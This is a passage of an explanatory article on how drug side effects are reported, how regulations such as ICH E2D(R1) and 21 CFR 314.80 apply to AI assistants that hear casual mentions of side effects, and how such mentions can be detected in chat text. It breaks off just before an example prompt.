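# What an AI assistant should do when a user mentions a side effect of a medicine

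## How side effects are reported, and why casual mentions matter

Pharmacovigilance is the collection and study of reports of harm from medicines once they are in use. Clinical trials cover a limited number of people for a limited time, so rare reactions often emerge only after a medicine goes on sale. Regulators then depend heavily on doctors, pharmacists and patients to notice and report problems. Many people now mention these problems to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, some of them without intending to report anything.

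Suppose a user types: "Can you shorten this email to my boss? Sorry if I'm slow, my lips have been a bit swollen since I started lisinopril on Monday."

Lisinopril is a common blood pressure medicine. Swelling of the lips is a rare but well-known reaction to it, and the swelling can spread to the tongue and throat and close the airway, so the remark may describe the start of an emergency. It also contains much of the information a regulator needs to record a suspected side effect. But the user made the remark in private, as an apology, while asking for help with an email. The assistant can warn the user about the swelling in a sentence or two. Passing the remark on to someone else is different, because the user never asked for that. A mention like this one, from a user who is not trying to report a side effect, is a casual disclosure.

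### Events, reactions and reports

Regulators use two terms for what people usually call a side effect. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) gives the current international definitions. It is the EU edition of a standard from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, and it took effect in the EU in March 2026.

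An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in someone who has taken a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. A man who starts a cholesterol drug and breaks his wrist on an icy step a week later has had an adverse event. An adverse drug reaction is a harmful, unintended response to a medicine, where a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. A rash that appears two days into a course of antibiotics is an example.

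A person reporting a side effect does not have to prove that the medicine caused it. When a patient or doctor volunteers a report, that is enough for regulators to count the event as a suspected reaction, even if the reporter has no view on the cause. The lisinopril user does not have to rule out a new lip balm as the cause. Trained assessors consider the timing, whether the problem cleared when the patient stopped the medicine and returned when they restarted it, and other explanations. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) describes these criteria.

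How quickly a manufacturer (the company legally responsible for the medicine on the market) must act on an event depends largely on whether the event is serious and whether it is unexpected. Both words have technical meanings. An event is serious if it is fatal, life-threatening or disabling, causes or prolongs a hospital stay, is a birth defect, or is medically important in a comparable way. A pounding headache that passes by evening is severe but does not meet this definition. Intensive emergency-room treatment for an allergic tightening of the airways does, even if the hospital does not admit the patient. "Life-threatening" means that the patient was in danger of dying at the time, so an event that would have been dangerous only if it had been worse does not qualify. Slight swelling of the lips meets none of the other criteria, but a medical reviewer could still class it as medically important,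 and therefore serious, because it might need treatment to keep the airway open.

An event is "unexpected" if it is missing from the medicine's current official labelling, or is more severe or more specific than the labelling describes, whether or not it surprises the patient. Lip swelling on lisinopril is expected because the labelling warns of it. If a label lists mild changes in liver tests and a patient goes into liver failure, the failure is unexpected. A death from a listed reaction is also unexpected unless the label states that the reaction can be fatal. A manufacturer that cannot decide whether an event is expected must treat it as unexpected.

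A regulator would therefore learn little from a report of the lisinopril user's symptom, which is already on the label, but the user may gain a great deal from hearing that it is a known reaction. A report could matter far more to everyone else if the medicine was launched last month and no label lists the symptom.

A case report (formally, an individual case safety report) is the record of an adverse event in one patient that goes to a regulator. It must meet four minimum criteria:

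- an adverse event, such as swollen lips
- a suspect medicine, such as lisinopril
- an identifiable patient, meaning enough detail to show that a specific person exists: an age, a sex or a set of initials will do, but "a few patients" will not
- an identifiable reporter, meaning a real person who supplies the facts, whether patient, relative or doctor, and who may ask to stay anonymous

The list does not include a diagnosis or a doctor's agreement. The lisinopril message includes the event and the medicine, but it is harder to say whether someone typing into a chat window counts as an identifiable patient and reporter.

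Regulators also distinguish reports by how they came about. A spontaneous report is one that someone volunteers, as when a patient rings the manufacturer or a pharmacist fills in the regulator's form. A solicited report comes from an organised programme, such as patient support or market research. For example, a nurse working for the manufacturer phones patients every month about their injections, and one patient mentions a fever. The patient may have mentioned it only because the nurse asked, and nobody might otherwise have linked it to the drug. Someone therefore has to judge the cause in solicited reports, and the report goes to the regulator only if the reporter or the manufacturer thinks a link is at least a reasonable possibility.

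Reports that patients volunteer after publicity about a medicine still count as spontaneous, not solicited. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* (Berrewaerts, Delbecque and colleagues, 2016) describes a Dutch television programme on statins, the common cholesterol drugs, after which patients' reports rose for a while but professionals' reports did not. A casual mention to an AI assistant is harder to classify, because the user volunteers it but possibly not to anyone who collects side effect reports. The classification depends largely on who runs the assistant.

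### From the patient to the database

Patients and clinicians can report side effects directly to a regulator. In the United States they use MedWatch, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) reporting programme, and in the United Kingdom they use the Yellow Card scheme. Each EU country has a national system that sends reports to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database. US patients have been able to report since the 1960s, according to Berrewaerts and colleagues, whereas EU rules gave patients this option only in July 2012.

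The other route is through the manufacturer. A patient or doctor tells the company, which must by law pass the report on within set deadlines. The share of reports submitted this way varies by country. Dedefo and colleagues examined 17,897 spontaneous reports on three classes of diabetes medicine from 2014 to 2023, and found that manufacturers had submitted 55% of the Canadian reports but only 24% of the British ones.

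Reports to the FDA now go into the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It replaced the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), the database behind most US research on side effects, whose data the FDA moved to AEMS on March 11, 2026. AEMS is also meant to absorb or display the agency's separate collections on vaccines, medical devices, foods, tobacco and animal products. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, and it now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) reports that FAERS alone received more than two million case reports in 2025, nearly three times the 2011 volume. The World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden, pools reports from national programmes.

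A single report rarely settles anything. Analysts look for patterns across many, and a common method is to ask whether an event turns up more often among reports on one medicine than among reports on all the others. Let *a* be the number of reports that pair the medicine with the event, *b* the medicine's other reports, *c* the reports that pair the event with any other medicine, and *d* all the rest. The proportional reporting ratio is then

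(*a* / (*a* + *b*)) ÷ (*c* / (*c* + *d*)).

In an invented example, a new medicine has 1,000 reports, 40 of which (4%) mention hearing loss. Among 500,000 reports on other medicines, 2,000 (0.4%) mention it. The ratio of the two percentages is 10, which is a reason to investigate further. Reviewers read the individual cases, researchers may run studies in medical records, and the regulator can change the label if the evidence supports the link. The ratio does not give the risk to a person taking the medicine, because the database doesn't record how many people took it without trouble.

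By the same arithmetic, if nineteen in every twenty reports are never filed, whatever the medicine or event, the ratio stays at 10 but rests on two cases of hearing loss instead of forty, and two cases are easy to dismiss. If reports are missing unevenly, the ratio itself is wrong.

### How much goes unreported

The usual estimate of how many adverse drug reactions go unreported comes from Hazell and Shakir's systematic review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). The review covers 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions, in hospitals or general practices, and then worked out how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 82% and 98%. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in general practice, where the median unreported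 share was 80% in the studies that separated them out, but in the comparable hospital studies it was still 95%. In 19 studies that each followed specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

That review is twenty years old and predates patient reporting in much of Europe. Later estimates vary much more. In *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017), Alatawi and Hansen divided the number of known adverse events in FAERS by estimates of how much Americans used each drug, then compared the result with the rate expected from labels and published studies. For statins, the database contained between about 0.01% and 44% of the expected events, depending on the event. For biologics (medicines made from living cells) and drugs whose effective dose is close to the toxic one, it contained roughly 20% to 33% of the minimum expected number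 of serious events. Some pairs of drug and event came out above 100%, which shows how rough the expected numbers are.

Reporting rates vary widely, even for severe reactions that are hard to overlook. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets. The national programme had received reports of 4% of 674 episodes. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. It seems safer to say that most reactions, including dangerous ones, go unreported than to treat 94% as a fixed rate of under-reporting.

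Part of the reason is that many people don't know they can report side effects. Berrewaerts and colleagues cite a figure that only 8.5% of people in the UK knew about the Yellow Card scheme in 2009. But people who know they can report don't always do so. *Patients under-reporting adverse drug reactions* (Liotta, 2024) describes a survey of 544 Australian adults taking at least one medicine. About three quarters had had a reaction, and fewer than half of those had reported it, although more than half of all respondents knew that they could. 39% did not think their reaction was serious enough. People who consider a symptom too minor to report officially may still mention it while asking for something else, which is the main reason to think casual mentions could contain information that official systems never receive.

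### What patients' reports are worth

The obvious worry is that patients' accounts are thin or unreliable next to those of clinicians. The evidence on formal reports is mostly reassuring. Dedefo and colleagues measured what share of the basic fields each report had filled in:

| Source of the report | Canada | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and other consumers, direct to the regulator | 82% | 80% |
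| Healthcare professionals, direct to the regulator | 82% | 82% |
| Manufacturers | 57% | 69% |

Companies may lose detail when they pass reports on, or they may never have received it. The test was modest, though, covering six fields in Canada and four in the UK. The public data also didn't show how long after starting the medicine the problem began, and leaving that out halves a report's score on the Uppsala centre's own completeness scale. The lisinopril user roughly gives this time by saying "since I started lisinopril on Monday." Only 4% of the Canadian reports and 7% of the British ones came directly from consumers, and those consumers may well have been unusually careful.

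Patients also notice different things from professionals. Dedefo and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 11 studies in which 6% to 66% of the reactions patients described were missing from their medical records. Berrewaerts and colleagues summarise a comparison of 5,180 patient reports with 20,949 professional reports made to the Yellow Card scheme between 2005 and 2007. Similar proportions were serious, but patients described their reactions in more detail and said more about the effect on their lives. Their reports helped identify 47 serious reactions that were not yet in the official product information. In a Dutch comparison of reports on antidepressants, patients more often mentioned apathy, sexual problems and weight gain.

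All of this evidence comes from people who deliberately filed a report. A brief mention in a chat will usually contain less information, and nobody should assume it is as useful.

### How many people tell an assistant

Many people use chatbots for health, however. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one health purpose and 22% used them for information about treatments. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% had used chatbots for health information in the past year.

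West Health (2026), a US non-profit group, and the pollster Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 and found that one in four, equivalent to over 66 million people, had used AI for health information or advice. Of the recent users, 46% had wanted to understand a medication's side effects, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information*. That is 11% or 12% of all adults, and YouGov found 12% in its own poll.

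By January 2026, more than 230 million people worldwide were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to figures from its developer, OpenAI, in Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Health made up more than 5% of all prompts, according to OpenAI figures in TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day*.

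Some users describe their symptoms to an AI assistant instead of a doctor, who might have filed a report. PBS (2026) carried an Associated Press story about Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan on weight-loss injections, who consults ChatGPT about her symptoms and does not call her doctor. "I'll just basically let ChatGPT know my status, how I'm feeling," she told the reporter.

Davis raises her symptoms on purpose, unlike someone who mentions a side effect while asking an assistant to shorten an email. The polls asked people about seeking health information, so that person would probably not think to mention the exchange to a pollster. The number of casual disclosures assistants receive is therefore unknown, and the survey figures are a poor guide to it.

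## Who has a duty to report

A drug manufacturer must deal with every side effect report that reaches it, by whatever route, but regulators do not expect it to search for reports in places it does not run. If the lisinopril user mentions swollen lips to an assistant on the manufacturer's own website, the manufacturer must deal with that remark. The same remark typed into ChatGPT probably creates no legal duty for anyone.

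### Reports that reach the manufacturer

The main US rule is section 314.80 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 1985 and is published online in the government's eCFR as *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. A company that holds the approval for a medicine must promptly review all the adverse event information it has "obtained or otherwise received" from any source, in the United States or abroad. The rule lists marketing, studies and scientific papers only as examples, so it also covers a message to the company's chatbot, but not a message the company never receives. Separate sections of the regulations apply much the same duties to generic medicines and biologics.

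The company must report an event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. It can include other events in a periodic report, due every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. Lisinopril first went on sale in the 1980s and its label warns of lip swelling, so the company behind a long-established brand would put the user's remark in its annual report, even if a reviewer classed the swelling as serious. The company has 60 days after the anniversary of the approval to send that report. If the user wrote on the day after an anniversary, the FDA might not see the remark for fourteen months.

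EU deadlines are tighter for reactions that are already on the label. Under Article 107 of Directive 2001/83/EC, companies have 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction, whether or not it is expected, and 90 days to report a non-serious one. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, cites the 90-day limit in EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2024), a collection of responses to the draft of the international guideline. (EMA is the European Medicines Agency.)

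New information can shorten the time a company has to report. Suppose a European company has logged the lip swelling as non-serious, which gives it 90 days to report, and the user writes again to say they have been admitted to hospital. The event is now serious, and the company has 15 days from the second message.

The US definition of an adverse event includes overdose, abuse, withdrawal and any failure of the medicine to work as expected. A user who tells a US manufacturer's assistant "these tablets do nothing for me" has therefore described an adverse event. Under the international guideline, E2D(R1), the company should record such a remark but send a case report only where local rules require one.

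### Where the manufacturer has to look

E2D(R1) is more specific about the internet than the US regulation is. In the European Medicines Agency's edition, the main distinction is between digital platforms that are the manufacturer's responsibility and those that are not. A manufacturer is responsible for any platform that it owns, controls or operates, or that someone else runs on its behalf. Giving money to a charity that hosts a patient forum does not in itself make the manufacturer responsible for the forum, as long as the manufacturer controls none of its content.

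A manufacturer should screen its own platforms for adverse events often enough to meet the reporting deadlines. On these platforms, day zero (when the deadline starts to run) is the date when someone posted enough information to meet the four minimum criteria for a case report, even if no employee read the post until later. If a patient leaves a complete account on a company website on June 1 and staff first read it on June 12, the company has four days left to submit a 15-day report.

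The industry group EFPIA complained that the draft did not make clear when the reporting period started for side effects posted on a company's own platform, and it suggested a sentence that tied day zero to the time of posting. The final guideline contains almost the same sentence. Gedeon Richter, a Hungarian drug company, wanted an exemption for company websites unrelated to medicines, such as pages about awards or charity work, but the final text has none. In an example from the training material by ICH (2025), the international council behind the guideline, a company has to handle a side effect reported through its job advertisements page as an ordinary spontaneous report.

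Regulators do not expect a manufacturer to screen platforms that are not its responsibility. If the company chooses to look anyway, and does so in a planned way, its work counts as organised data collection. An example is "social listening", in which a company analyses what people write about its product on social media. The company should then have a document that covers five things:

- the purpose of the exercise
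- the source of the data
- which data it will collect, and for what period
- how it will review the data
- how it will handle any adverse events it finds

The company doesn't have to search for adverse events beyond the review it has planned. Any it finds are solicited reports, and the usual test of causation applies. Day zero is the date when a reviewer recognises a case that meets the minimum criteria. If a company downloads a year of forum posts on March 1 and an analyst reaches a post about hearing loss on March 20, day zero is March 20, even if the patient wrote the post the previous summer.

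A drug company's employee might also come across a complaint about one of its medicines by accident, for example while scrolling through Instagram. The company had no duty to look for the complaint, but once an employee has seen it, the company has to review it and collect the details that local rules require. If the case qualifies for reporting, the company sends it to the regulator as a spontaneous report.

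Contractors count as part of the company for all these purposes. Outside the special rules for platforms and scientific papers, the reporting period starts when anyone who works for the manufacturer, including a service provider, has enough information for a valid case. The contract should specify who passes on what information and how quickly, but the manufacturer remains responsible for meeting the deadline. ICH applies the same principle when a manufacturer pays a lifestyle influencer to talk about a disease. If the influencer's subscribers describe side effects in the comments, the contract should ensure that those comments reach the company in time.

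### Which rules are in force

ICH's regulators endorsed E2D(R1) in September 2025, and the EU adopted it three days later. It took effect there on March 18, 2026. EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) gave companies until September 18, 2026, to change their procedures. Companies can choose whether to apply the new definition of a patient support programme to programmes that began before that date.

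The FDA issued its version, *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data*, as final guidance in March 2026. It is the same in substance on digital platforms, but it is not legally binding, and "should" in its text means a recommendation. A US manufacturer that ignored the guidance could still breach section 314.80, which is binding.

Module VI of the EU's good pharmacovigilance practices also gives detailed instructions on case reports. The current version still applies wherever E2D(R1) defers to local requirements, but EMA intends to revise it to match the new guideline. *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)* (Bahri, 2025) lists the public consultation for the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* listed no open consultation in late August 2026.

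Some in the industry doubt that these extra reports are worth collecting. EUCOPE, another European trade body, told regulators that reports from support programmes and social media add noise to the search for new risks. It asked for these reports to have a separate category so that analysts could filter them out. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, wanted companies to do more and argued for systematic analysis of every medication error, off-label use and exposure in pregnancy, even when nobody was harmed.

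EUCOPE's objection is serious for casual disclosures, which may be numerous and lack detail. ICH has partly addressed it with new codes for reports from support programmes, market research and planned reviews of digital platforms. Analysts will be able to exclude those reports without companies having to discard them. But the codes will not help with reports from an assistant on an ordinary company website, because those reports are spontaneous and don't carry them.

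### Where an AI assistant fits

E2D(R1) does not mention AI assistants, so whether they count as digital platforms is a matter of interpretation. The guideline defines a digital platform as software and technology that carries information "between users". A literal reading might exclude chatbots, because a person typing to one is exchanging messages with software, not another user. But the guideline's open-ended list of examples includes apps as well as social media and chat rooms, and ICH's training material mentions a "chat box" as one route by which a report can reach a company. A regulator would probably treat a manufacturer's assistant as a company platform.

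The manufacturer would have to handle the report on either reading, because the patient has sent it to the company, but the reading could change when the reporting period starts. Under the rule for company platforms, it starts when the patient posts the message. Under the guideline's general rule, it starts when "any personnel" of the manufacturer or its contractors obtain the information, and software is not personnel. A company might therefore argue that it has no deadline until a person reads the transcript. This argument would be risky, because the US deadline runs from the company's receipt of the information, and a message stored on the company's server looks very much like one it has received. It would also favour companies that never read their chats.

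A report is spontaneous if a user mentions a side effect to an assistant that is open to any visitor to a company's website, and solicited if the assistant belongs to a patient support programme. E2D(R1) defines such a programme as one in which patients enrol to get help with their medicine or condition, patients and the company can communicate in both directions, and the company either asks for medical information or could foresee receiving it.

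ICH's training examples exclude a website that only presents educational material and a service that texts dosing reminders and accepts no reply except a request to stop. Adding an AI assistant could bring either of them within the definition, because patients would be able to write whatever they liked and the company could foresee that some would describe how the medicine was affecting them. If one part of a combined programme meets the definition, reports from every part become solicited, including what a patient tells the firm that delivers the medicine.

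Suppose the lisinopril user adds their age, which makes them an identifiable patient, and sends the same message to four assistants. In the first two rows, the manufacturer is the company that makes the user's tablets.

| Assistant | Who must act | By when | Type of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the manufacturer's public website | The manufacturer | EU: 15 days from the message if the swelling is serious, 90 days if not. US: the next periodic report, because the reaction is on the label | Spontaneous |
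| In the manufacturer's patient support programme | The manufacturer, even if a contractor runs the programme | EU: the same limits, if the user or the manufacturer thinks lisinopril could be the cause. US: the next periodic report, or none if the FDA treats the programme as a study | Solicited |
| A pharmacy's or clinic's | Depends on local rules for health professionals | Depends on the same rules; the manufacturer's clock starts only if it learns of the case | Spontaneous, if the pharmacy or clinic reports it |
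| General-purpose | Nobody, under section 314.80 or E2D(R1) | No deadline | None, unless the user or someone else reports it |

If the symptom were serious and missing from the label, the US deadline in the first row would be 15 days. The second row would have the same deadline if the manufacturer also concluded that the medicine could be responsible. Under section 314.80, companies have to send 15-day reports from studies only if they reach that conclusion, and they can leave other events from studies out of their periodic reports. The regulation does not mention support programmes, so the "none" in the second row depends on whether the FDA would extend the exception for studies to them.

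The test of causation would probably make little difference in this case. The swelling began after the user started a medicine known to cause it, so a reviewer would find it hard to rule out a link. The test would matter more for a vague complaint such as tiredness, which a company could reasonably judge unrelated and not report.

The user may also name a medicine that the programme doesn't cover. Someone enrolled in a programme for a weight-loss injection might mention a blood pressure tablet, such as lisinopril, from the same manufacturer. EFPIA asked ICH to confirm that such a report would count as spontaneous, but the final guideline does not address it. It is often unclear who made the tablet, because many companies sell lisinopril and patients rarely give a brand. Under E2D(R1), a company should presume that a medicine in a scientific paper is its own unless it can show otherwise. The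 guideline has no such instruction for chats, but a cautious company would probably do the same.

A pharmacy's duty to report depends on its other roles. In the United States, health professionals report side effects of most medicines voluntarily. E2D(R1) notes that some other places require them to report. If a pharmacy runs a support programme for a manufacturer, it is a contractor and the second row applies. If a pharmacy chain sells an approved medicine with its own name on the label as distributor, section 314.80 applies to the chain directly. The chain must then report a serious, unexpected event to the FDA within 15 days, or it can instead send each serious report to the company that holds the approval within five days of receiving it.

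In countries that require pharmacists or doctors to report side effects, an assistant can make it harder to tell whether that duty applies. If a patient tells a pharmacy's chatbot about swollen lips and no member of staff reads the conversation, it is much less clear that any professional knows about them than if the patient had told the pharmacist at the counter.

### What AI companies have to do

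Section 314.80 applies to companies that hold a medicine's approval and to firms named on its label as manufacturer, packer or distributor. The EU's good pharmacovigilance practices apply to manufacturers, medicines regulators and the EMA. Neither set of rules requires an AI company that doesn't sell or label the medicine to pass on the lisinopril user's message, even if its model recognises the side effect and warns the user.

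These rules cover only medicines, and laws on AI, medical devices or consumer protection might impose other duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires some developers to report serious incidents in which an AI system causes harm. A chatbot might cause such an incident by telling the user to ignore the swelling, but the user's mention of a reaction to a tablet would not be one.

An AI company can take on reporting responsibilities by working for a manufacturer. If it runs the assistant on the manufacturer's website, it is a contractor, and the contract should specify how quickly it tells the manufacturer about possible side effects. Its responsibilities are less clear if it only supplies the underlying model and the manufacturer runs everything else, because its computers process the patient's words but its staff may never see them. The two companies would be wise to agree in writing who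 reads the transcripts.

Other commercial arrangements could also give a manufacturer duties over what users tell a general-purpose assistant. If a manufacturer paid for a health feature in the assistant, the guideline's allowance for donations would cover the manufacturer only if it had no control over the content. If an AI company sold extracts from users' chats to a manufacturer for market research, the manufacturer would have to record and assess any adverse events it found in them. In both cases, the manufacturer would still have the duty to report to the regulator.

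### How companies lose the reports they receive

A manufacturer with a clear duty to report can still fail to pass on the reports it receives. In June 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that British inspectors had found about 80,000 reports at Roche that the company had not checked for suspected side effects. Roche had collected them through a patient support programme in the United States. They included 15,161 deaths, and it was not known whether the patients' illnesses or their medicines were responsible. Under E2D(R1), companies should review everything they receive through such a programme for adverse events.

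A more recent case shows how reports get lost one at a time. On March 5, 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to the US arm of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the semaglutide injections Ozempic and Wegovy. FDA's *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026) describes what inspectors found at the company between January 13 and February 7, 2025. The failures did not involve AI, but a badly designed assistant could repeat most of them.

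Novo Nordisk's written procedure allowed staff to drop a report if the person who made it thought the medicine was not to blame. One patient who had a disabling stroke while taking liraglutide, an older drug related to semaglutide, told the company that the two were unconnected, and staff rejected the case. US rules require companies to report serious, unexpected events like this one whether or not anyone thinks the medicine caused them. Novo Nordisk noted in its investigation that the procedure was consistent with foreign rules, so the same conversation could require a report in one country and not in another. The company discovered the problem in April 2024 and closed its investigation that December, but the faulty definition was still in the current procedure when the inspectors arrived.

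This failure is especially relevant to casual remarks, because people often play down their symptoms. The lisinopril user might have written that the swelling was "probably just my new lip balm". An assistant that discarded the remark for that reason would make the same mistake as Novo Nordisk's staff.

Staff and contractors also voided reports for lacking a patient identifier when the original records contained one. In one case, a consumer reported the death of a man who had taken semaglutide. The company ruled the report invalid, but FDA inspectors then found the identifier in the source documents. A chat system could lose information in a similar way if a user gave their age ten messages before mentioning a side effect and the system passed on only the sentence that mentioned it.

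Another report was delayed in a review queue. On December 9, 2024, a consumer told the company about having suicidal thoughts while taking semaglutide. The case went to medical review a week later. The company's procedure required reviewers to finish by the tenth day, but nobody reviewed the case until February 3, 2025, after the inspectors had pointed it out. The FDA received the report on February 5, 58 days after the consumer made it and 43 days after the deadline. Software that flagged the original message within seconds would not have helped if the flag had gone into the same queue.

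The company's follow-up rules were also wrong, because they did not require staff to seek more information from members of the public who had not explicitly agreed to further contact. One such person reported that a patient on semaglutide had died, and the company closed the case without investigating it or telling the FDA. US reporting rules do not require consent for follow-up, although privacy law may impose its own conditions. In another case, a doctor told a company representative that a patient on semaglutide had become depressed and died by suicide. The company's procedure called for two attempts to learn more about any reported death, but it had no record of any attempt. It had still not submitted the case when the FDA sent its letter, more than a year after the inspection.

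Novo Nordisk said it had removed the consent requirement, revised its definitions and begun daily checks of cases waiting for review. It also searched its old files for reports it should have sent. The FDA judged these answers inadequate, mainly because the company had not given enough detail to show that the changes would work. The agency suspected "systemic failures" and was concerned that the problems might extend to all the company's products.

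Call-centre contractors had made some of the mistakes, but the FDA held Novo Nordisk responsible for them. The company had replaced one contractor in October 2023 and produced new training material, but valid reports still went missing for lack of an identifier. It then planned to move the work in-house and have health professionals take the reports. The FDA replied that the company had not explained how the new call centre would operate or how it would make sure the centre followed the rules.

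## Noticing a side effect in ordinary conversation

The assistant has to notice that the message mentions a side effect before anyone can warn the lisinopril user or file a report. To do this, it must find a medicine and an unwanted medical event in the message, and decide whether the speaker presents the event as having happened to a real person who is taking or has taken that medicine.

A detector can judge only what a message claims. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) points out that text analysis can't establish whether someone uses opioids, because anything people post online may be false. Likewise, a detector can't confirm that a user who reports swollen lips has them. It also doesn't have to decide whether the medicine caused the event.

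### Reading the lisinopril message

The lisinopril user apologised for being slow because "my lips have been a bit swollen since I started lisinopril on Monday." A good system would extract four things from this remark:

- **Medicine:** lisinopril, started on Monday
- **Event:** swollen lips, mild so far and still present
- **Person:** the user ("my lips")
- **Status:** stated as fact, with no "if" or "might"

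The word "since" ties the swelling to the medicine. "A bit" describes how bad the swelling is and casts no doubt on whether it happened. High blood pressure does not make lips swell, so the user isn't describing a symptom of the illness. The apology is addressed to the assistant and is not part of the email, so the user probably didn't paste it from someone else's text.

An assistant is most likely to miss this disclosure if it sorts messages by topic first. The user asked for help with editing, so a system that checks only health questions for side effects would never examine the apology. The assistant has to check the whole of every message, whatever the user is asking for.

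### Hard cases

Small changes in wording can decide whether a message counts. All the messages in this table are invented.

| Hard case | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Illness being treated | "I've had a headache every day since I started amlodipine." | "I took ibuprofen for my headache." |
| Negation | "No rash from the amoxicillin, but I can't keep food down." | "A week on amoxicillin and no rash." |
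| Hypothetical question | "Can metformin upset your stomach? Mine's been awful since I started it." | "Can metformin upset your stomach? I start it tomorrow." |
| Fiction | "Make this into a funny story: I took zolpidem and sleepwalked into next door's garden." | "Write a story about a man who takes zolpidem and sleepwalks." |
| Homework | "I'm using myself as the example in my nursing essay. I got a dry cough on ramipril." | "A 54-year-old man on ramipril develops a dry cough. Explain the mechanism." |
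| Second-hand account | "Mum's ankles have swollen up since she went on amlodipine." | "I read that amlodipine makes people's ankles swell." |
| Slang and misspelling | "day 3 on zolof and im a total zombie" | "Took my Zoloft and watched a zombie film." |
| Medicine named much earlier | "I started lisinopril on Monday," and ten messages later, "My lips are swollen." | "My dad takes lisinopril," and ten messages later, "My lips are swollen." |
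| Lack of effect (US) | "A month on omeprazole and my heartburn is as bad as ever." | "My heartburn is awful, so I'm buying omeprazole tonight." |
| Overdose | "I took my digoxin twice by mistake and I've been throwing up since." | "What should I do if I ever take my digoxin twice?" |
| Withdrawal | "I stopped venlafaxine on Friday and keep getting electric shocks in my head." | "I'm stopping venlafaxine next week and dreading it." |

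Side effects can be hard to tell apart from the illness being treated. Li and Lin (2026) note in *Adverse Drug Reaction Detection on Social Media Based on Large Language Models* that the symptoms a medicine relieves often resemble the ones it causes. Sometimes they are the same symptom. A person who starts an antidepressant for anxiety and becomes more anxious may have a side effect, a medicine that isn't working, or a bad week. A US manufacturer's system should flag the user's message in any of these cases, since all three count as adverse events under US rules.

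Negation is easy to misread because people often describe symptoms in negative terms, such as "I can't sleep" or "my hands won't stop shaking." Software that discarded every sentence with a "not" in it would miss most reports of insomnia.

A hypothetical question such as "Can metformin upset your stomach?", sent on its own, is difficult because it falls between the two messages in the table. The user may be about to start the tablets or may already have an upset stomach. They have not said that a side effect occurred, so the system should not record one, although the assistant could reasonably ask whether they have had one.

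Homework questions, by contrast, can look too much like good reports. The exam question about ramipril gives a medicine, an event, and the patient's age and sex, which is more than most casual remarks contain. A detector that looked for complete information would be more likely to flag this question than a casual remark about a real side effect. Doctors also describe real patients in this style, so sometimes the wording won't show whether the patient is real.

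When a user names a medicine early in a conversation, the system has to remember both the medicine and who takes it. In the table's example, the remark about swollen lips is identical in both conversations, and only the first message shows whether the user or the user's father takes lisinopril. Users may also mention a medicine without naming it, as in "my new blood pressure tablet" or "the jab". These messages still describe something that happened to a person taking a medicine, so the system should flag them and identify the medicine later.

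### Methods and what they cost

**Keyword and dictionary matching** is the oldest method. The software compares each message with a list of medicines and a list of symptoms, and flags any message that contains one of each. It runs on an ordinary processor and costs almost nothing per message. But Li and Lin point out that the lists come from known reactions and depend on surface wording. A list built from official labels will therefore tend to miss unexpected reactions. It may also miss familiar ones, because an entry for "lip swelling" does not match "my lips have been a bit swollen" unless the software allows for different word forms and gaps between words. The software would also flag "I took ibuprofen for my headache", even though the headache is the reason for taking the medicine and not a side effect.

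**Trained entity recognisers** learn from texts in which people have marked the medicines and events. They use context as well as spelling, so they can pick out "zolof" or an unfamiliar description of a symptom. They usually need little computing power to run on every message, and most of the work is in marking the texts. This marking can be detailed. *A Dataset for Pharmacovigilance in German, French, and Japanese* (2024) uses 12 types of entity, four types of attribute and 13 types of relation between entities.

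A recogniser alone finds the medicine and the event but not how they are related, so it has the same difficulty with ibuprofen and the headache. Developers can add a second component for that. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) describes a medication chatbot in which one agent identifies the medicines in a message and another classifies the kind of question, such as a general query about adverse events. A similar component could distinguish users asking about a side effect from users having one.

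**Fine-tuned classifiers** give a yes or no for the whole message. Developers take a model that has already learned from general text and train it further on labelled examples, so it learns to make the judgement about ibuprofen directly. Li and Lin used an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Once trained, it runs on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card released in 2020. But a yes does not identify the medicine or the event, so another step has to extract them. A classifier may also do badly on kinds of text missing from its training examples, and a collection of drug reviews is unlikely to include an apology in a request to edit an email.

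**Prompting a large language model** requires no training. The developer writes out the definition and sends it with each message. A suitable instruction might read:

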